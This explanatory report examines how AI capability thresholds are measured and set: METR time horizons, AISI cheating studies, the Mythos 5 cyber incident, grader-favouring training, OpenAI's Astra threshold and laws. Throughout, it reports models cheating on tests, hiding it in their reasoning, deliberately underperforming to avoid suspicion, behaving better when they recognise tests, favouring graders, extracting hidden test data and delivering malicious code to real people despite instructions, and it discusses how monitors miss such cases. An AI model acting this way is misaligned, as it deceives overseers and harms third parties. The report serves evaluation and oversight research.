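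METR reached this point in 2026 with its main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled person, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the model had nearly exhausted the test, which had few tasks long enough to show its limits. In May, METR warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a capability threshold had been set at a time horizon of 40 hours, no test could have shown whether a model had reached it.

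### When a weak test makes a model look weak

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time. If testers do this badly, they measure their own set-up as much as the model, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A company relying on the lower score might have concluded that Astra was far below a threshold it had already passed.

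Kelly and colleagues found that one setting, how much a model reasons before it answers, can greatly change its score. Moving Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to high effort raised its score for getting all 16 attempts right from 35% to 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Because the gain varies this much, testers can't apply one standard correction to a score from a weak set-up.

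Refusals can also look like inability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on this harmless exam. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a model might refuse far more often, and someone who removed its safeguards might get the answers. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to separate refusals from limits on capability, and to ask for the same knowledge in several ways.

Before the main test, METR tries different set-ups on a small group of practice tasks and fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability. Using separate tasks prevents testers from tuning the set-up to the main test. But a failed search for a better set-up doesn't prove that none exists, and a user may find one after release. A score on a capability test is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the model's full ability. The score may understate that ability even with a cooperative model, and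 the problem gets worse if a model recognises the test and holds back.

### A margin for growth between tests

Because a model can cross a threshold between tests, the company needs an alert level, a lower score at which it has to act. If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in the *t* months between tests. The alert level is the threshold divided by this growth factor and by the possible measurement error.

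The growth rate is uncertain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis of METR's earlier results, found that time horizons doubled about every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Progress has probably sped up since. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured capability differently here, but if time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would now double about every 2.15 months.

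Outsiders can't fully check the newer figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Measurement error is at least as important. METR (2026) used about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and estimated that the choice of tasks often made time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the uncertainty interval was 5.5 times the central estimate.

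Suppose that a company sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, tests every three months and needs two weeks to get the results. A model could then grow for three and a half months before the company knew about it. The alert levels would be:

| Growth | Measurement could be 2 times too low | Measurement could be 5.5 times too low |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doubles every 4.3 months | 11.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
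| Doubles every 2.15 months | 6.5 hours | 2.4 hours |

These levels are cautious because each one combines the assumed growth with the largest error in its column, but they show how much of the scale a margin can take up. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was already above all four in early 2026. A company that finds such levels unworkable can test more often. Monthly tests would raise the 6.5-hour level to about 12 hours. The company can also invest in better measurement, which would help even more in the worst case here. The lower levels have the advantage of falling within the range METR's tasks could measure.

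The calculation assumes that each doubling is equally hard, which isn't true across the whole scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more evenly above 30 minutes, where all of these alert levels lie.

The human task times behind the measure are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how fast the margin should grow than to where the threshold should be. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving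 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a strong reason not to use METR's trend to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about dangers such as hacking, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked, as METR's graders can.

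These growth rates compare successive released models, so they give little information about how quickly a single model changes during training. A company could instead test each time the total computing power used in a run increases by a fixed percentage, such as 10%. If training sped up, the tests would happen more often. The company would still have to learn from its own earlier runs how much a model can gain from another 10%, and base the margin on the largest gain it had seen rather than the average.

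## When the model being tested affects the result

Acceptance tests, and the calculations of how many trials they need, usually rely on the assumption that a system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A frontier AI model can break this assumption by earning the score without doing the task, by behaving better when it recognises a test, or by deliberately doing worse than it could. Training can make these problems worse, especially if developers train the model on the test itself.

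### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives models cybersecurity challenges in which they must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. Each challenge has rules about which systems the model may attack. AISI calls it cheating when a model takes a shortcut that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, such as looking up the solution online. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

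AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) used an AI monitor to read the full record of each run and look for cheating. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

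These are rates of attempted cheating, and people at AISI check the records so that successful cheating doesn't inflate its published scores. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. With 475 runs, GPT-5.4's rate is uncertain by at least three percentage points either way, so the smaller gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a lot.

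When asked, the models didn't consistently acknowledge that they had cheated, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't always reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it reasons at each step.

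### What a pass mark proves when a model cheats

The illustrative criterion for an automated researcher required a score of at least 50% on 200 tasks. Suppose a system that can honestly complete 45% of such tasks also cheats on some of those it would otherwise fail, and nobody notices:

| Share of otherwise failed tasks on which it cheats unnoticed | Expected score | Chance of passing |
|---:|---:|---:|
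| 0% | 45.0% | 9% |
| 5% | 47.8% | 29% |
| 10% | 50.5% | 58% |
| 20% | 56.0% | 96% |

In the 10% row, the system cheats successfully on about 11 of the 200 tasks, or 5.5% of its runs. That rate is below the lowest rate of attempted cheating that AISI found, yet it makes an inadequate system more likely to pass than to fail.

Adding more tasks would not help. If the test grew from 200 tasks to 2,000, a 45% system that never cheats would almost never pass, but a system that also cheats on 10% of its failures would see its chance of passing rise from 58% to 68%. This is because its expected score is above the pass mark, and extra tasks reduce the effect of luck. Better detection would help. If reviewers caught four out of five cheats and marked them as failures, the cheating system's chance of passing the 200-task test would fall to about 15%.

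Marking detected cheating as a failure makes sense when a high score is meant to show that a system is useful. It is less cautious in a test for dangerous abilities, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly, and finding the shortcut may itself take hacking skill.

METR (2026) had to choose between scoring rules when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

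| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a company had set a danger threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under METR's usual scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above it under the other two rules. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. Because the scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, a company should choose the rule before the test, along with the set-up.

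### Behaviour that depends on recognising a test

In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on cybersecurity challenges with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

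To find out how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave eight models 100 simulated challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated:

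| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate the danger, since a model that treats its surroundings as fake might act more carefully in a real network. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. The newer Claude models' figures may understate the danger, since a model that suspects its alignment is being tested may hold back. These models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs.

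The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 could therefore mean that Opus 5.5 is better aligned, better at recognising tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate these explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but apparently for a different reason. When it didn't attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. Both models would pass a criterion of "no attacks in 100 challenges", but GPT-5.5 might start to fail if attacking became easier.

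The researchers also replayed the original incident with simulated tools and compared what models did with what they said. Six of the seven models compared frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in every observed run when the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person or that the internet connection was real. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The difference between what models said and did depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question, but a good answer in an interview is clearly weak evidence of what a model will do in the middle of a long task.

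How often models mention being tested is also hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. In AISI's challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol stated more often than GPT-5.5 that its surroundings were simulated, so a rate measured in one test may not apply to another.

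### Deliberate underperformance

There is much less evidence of models deliberately scoring low. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case shows a model lowering its score because of how someone might react to it, although the model was hiding that it had cheated, not that it had a dangerous ability.

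This matters most for capability thresholds, where a high score can bring restrictions. If a model can complete 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails one in five of those, it scores 48% and stays below an alert level of 50%. To detect this, the company would have to examine the model's failures rather than its successes, and a deliberate mistake can look just like a genuine one.

### Training that favours the grader

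Suppose during reinforcement learning one model tries to do what its developers want and another tries to get high scores from its grader. They behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test cannot tell them apart.

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

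The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

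The late version therefore kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed doing so would score well. A company that tested it only under that belief would have found it fairly honest. A higher pass mark wouldn't have revealed the difference, because the problem was the test conditions.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. A version trained to cheat on tests was also more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original. Its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

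The o3 result may not apply to released models, which do receive safety training, or to tasks other than coding, which the experiments mostly covered. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 favoured the grader more strongly on average, but the trend varied between evaluations. The study is best read as evidence that this kind of training can make a model favour its grader, not as an estimate of how often released models do so.

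### Why training on a test spoils it

A 20-word spelling test stops being good evidence of how well a pupil spells once the teacher hands out the list. An acceptance test can become weaker evidence in the same way when a company trains a model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer.

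Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

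Before this training, a low rate of misbehaviour was some evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere. Afterwards, a low rate might only mean that the model had learned how to act in that kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike those dilemmas it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

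Another set of training examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Because the examples looked so different from the test, the improvement was better evidence that the model's behaviour had changed more generally. The experiments used older and mostly smaller models, so the methods may work less well on the largest ones.

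A company can also spoil an audit without training on it, by using it to choose between training methods. Suppose the company tries 20 methods, none of which makes the model safe enough, and the audit wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 models passes. A company that chooses a method this way therefore needs a fresh audit for the acceptance decision.

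### Remedies and their limits

Hidden tests help keep the questions out of training, but they don't stop a model from finding the answers during the test. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about one task's hidden tests. Secrecy also doesn't help much against a model that favours its grader, if the model can guess what the grader wants without seeing the questions.

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a model to pass, but they often depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account METR published. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR believes testers would need deep access to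 the company's internal systems to establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, and they don't get that access in a traditional evaluation before release.

More realistic scenarios make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. But scenarios must become more realistic as models improve, as GPT-6 Astra's 89% rate shows. Realism can also be dangerous. Internet access made AISI's July challenges more realistic but also allowed Mythos 5 to reach real people, and AISI no longer enables it by default.

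A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude was told during a partner's cybersecurity evaluations that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a faulty set-up had given it that access. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said its surroundings were simulated.

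Reviewing the full record of a run can reveal cheating that the final score doesn't show, as well as misleading accounts of the work. AISI studied cases in which models continued sabotage discussed in their earlier reasoning. It found that the reasoning didn't match the actions in 65% of these cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

There are too many records for people to review. When Anthropic searched for more incidents like its four, an initial scan picked out 9.2 million records for closer review. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years, so Anthropic used Claude. A reviewing model can also miss incidents, particularly when the record contains a plausible excuse. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents, because Mythos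 5's faulty reasoning would have appeared to justify it.

Researchers can also look for evidence in the numerical activity that produces a model's answers. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training score, which suggests that the representation affected what the model did. But awareness of a grader isn't proof of bad intent, and training a model to remove the signal might only teach it to represent the grader in some other way.

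These remedies would work better if the criterion specified how to use them. For the automated researcher, the company could count cheating as failure and hide 50 known examples of cheating among the records that reviewers check. If the reviewers caught fewer than 45, the result would be void, and the system would keep its current permissions until a new test. The company could also void a test of good behaviour, with the same effect on permissions, if the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in more than, say, 5% of runs. Bad behaviour would still count as a failure, however often the model mentioned a test.

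Even this rule could backfire if developers trained the model to stop mentioning tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, which reassured METR somewhat because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. Besides reporting a test score, a company would then need to explain why the signs had disappeared, based on how it trained and monitored the model.

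## What AI companies' published thresholds require, and how they have been revised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy based on capability thresholds. For most frontier AI programmes, these thresholds are the closest thing to written stop criteria, but few contain numbers and few lead to a halt. The companies have revised their policies several times, in some cases just before a model reached the threshold being revised.

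### Three thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the most numbers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company document that took effect in July, says the threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. For example, if gains in computing power and training methods together multiply "effective scale" by 9 in a normal year, doubling the rate would fit two normal years of gains into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

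Anthropic plans to respond by researching stronger security, recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats, and publishing a report for outside review. None of these steps requires it to stop training. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that even a malicious employee couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed this version as current.

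A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk even during development.

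The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold similar to Anthropic's. A model reaches this threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework then calls for stronger protection against model theft, and for a safety case before release or large-scale internal use.

By the five-part yardstick, the three thresholds do as follows:

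| Part | Anthropic: automated research | OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Google DeepMind: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Yes: rate of AI progress, or cost of replacing researchers | Partly: ability to exploit unknown flaws, but no fixed test | Partly: ability to replace a team, but no fixed test |
| Number | Yes: twice the rate, or five times the cost | No: "many" systems | Partly: any team, at comparable cost |
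| Test conditions | Partly: a baseline, but no fixed index of capability | Partly: protected targets and no human help | No |
| Consequence | Partly: research, records and reports, but no halt | Partly: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | Partly: stronger security and a safety case |
| Who decides, by when | Partly: the chief executive and a safety officer; deadlines only for some reports | Partly: company leaders, with expert advice; no deadline | Partly: an internal governance body; no deadline |

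Anthropic's first policy named evaluations in advance, but the company dropped this in 2024 because its best tests changed often and fixed ones could miss new dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes tests with "pre-determined" performance levels that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. The framework doesn't include those levels, so outsiders can't compare them with a model's results.

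### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI applied such a threshold to its model Astra in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement. It responded by tightening security, monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, and pausing activities that didn't yet meet the new rules.

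On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it was the first model to do so. OpenAI had first run ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

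Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protected area for web pages and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results don't clearly meet the written threshold, which requires "many" kinds of target. A browser and an operating system are two. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "all together" was enough. This was probably the right decision, since waiting for Astra to break into more systems would have delayed the safeguards. But another company could have used the same wording and results to argue that its model was below the threshold.

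In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12, although OpenAI also had other protections and limited access to the most advanced abilities. OpenAI published no minimum refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether 85%, for example, would also have been enough.

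OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack its surroundings instead of solving a difficult task. Astra never tried to in these tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. Järviniemi and colleagues later found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of their simulated challenges, so its good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not carry over to theirs.

### When a company cannot rule a danger out

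When evidence is inconclusive about whether a model is above a threshold, a company can either treat the model as dangerous until evidence shows that it is below the threshold, or wait for evidence that it is above before treating it as dangerous.

In the earlier example, the danger threshold was a time horizon of 40 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was far lower, but its 95% interval extended to 66 hours. Under the first rule, the company could continue as before, because this result doesn't show that the model's time horizon is above 40 hours. Under the second, it would have to strengthen its safeguards, because the result doesn't rule that out.

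The second rule puts the burden of proof on the company, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms does. It also gives the company a reason to make its tests more precise, since that would let it clear more models.

In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra on 7 August, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. However, the framework doesn't define how sure OpenAI must be to rule a danger out. A company would have ruled out 40 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 if it relied on a best guess, but not if it required 95% confidence.

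Anthropic had a similar problem with its research threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because the commitment applies even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold.

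Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the current threshold was another close call. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models it had on 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. An estimate of 1.97 can't rule out a factor of two, so under OpenAI's rule Anthropic would have treated the threshold as met in the summer.

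Anthropic declared the criterion met on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for investors. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Forecasts are useful here because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecast.

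### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance what makes a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm) acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin. They may develop or release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

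The code therefore includes something close to an acceptance criterion, but the company sets the tiers and the margin. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the code. The framework's top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", although they use words like "many" that are hard to measure. It describes its tiers for loss of control as largely exploratory.

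California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also lets companies set their own thresholds. The largest frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to lower its standard quietly. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run.

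SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum probability for that harm, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is material.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. At the national level, AI companies have since agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's Altman described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent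 AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### Risk limits and capability thresholds

Regulators derived aviation's limit on harm itself, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, from airliners' historical accident rate. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each one failure per billion hours.

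Engineers check this by measuring how often parts fail and calculating how often several would fail together, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. If three independent computers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But if a shared fault disables all three once in a million hours, the true risk is about 1,000 times higher. Engineers therefore have to show that the failures are independent.

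Making AI safeguards fail independently is very difficult. Suppose a second safeguard also blocked 91.5% of the jailbreak requests that Astra received. Only about 0.7% of requests would get past both safeguards if they failed independently, but 8.5% would if both failed on the same prompts. Attackers make shared failures more likely because they look for prompts that defeat every safeguard, whereas a fault in one computer involves no deliberate attempt to make others fail.

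Even in aviation, a risk calculation can be wrong because its assumptions are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft caused software to push the nose down automatically. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault. A company that estimates AI risk has to rely on much less certain assumptions about what criminals, governments and the AI itself will do.

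Capability thresholds avoid much of this forecasting. OpenAI could observe that Astra broke into a hardened browser, and did not need to estimate how many criminals would try to misuse the model. A threshold can also prompt a company to act before any harm occurs, which matters for dangers with no accident record. But a capability is only a proxy for harm. A powerful model available to 20 trusted testers may be less dangerous than a weaker one available to 100 million people, but a capability threshold alone would put stricter conditions on the more powerful model.

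Numerical risk limits account for how many people use a model and how well its safeguards work. A company that sets one also has to reveal how much danger it considers acceptable. But if the limit for an incident with more than 50 deaths were 1 in 10,000 a year, and expert estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, a company could meet the limit by choosing an expert whose estimate was below it.

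A capability threshold can determine when a company must produce a risk estimate, and a numerical limit can help it judge that estimate. OpenAI already estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If it published these estimates with their ranges and main assumptions, critics could at least see whether it was choosing the most convenient figures. For now, an estimate whose range includes the limit should probably count as failing to rule out the danger.

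### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for industry-wide limits. Such limits need a measure that companies can apply to very different models. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) had proposed basing them partly on perplexity, a score that comes directly from pretraining.

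Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = *e*^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the first two losses below, and Pachocki's essay the third. The last two columns assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

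| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Companies can track the measure throughout pretraining with few resources, and testers don't have to find the right instructions to bring out a model's abilities. The measure also improves when a company finds a better pretraining method, progress that a limit on computing power would not reflect. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to build limits around.

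But Pachocki doesn't specify the most important numbers. He wants companies to commit to a first limit that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggests that the milestone for crossing it could be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He doesn't set the limit, define how well the new monitor must work or name the other measurements that would accompany perplexity. He expects transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but admits that he doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

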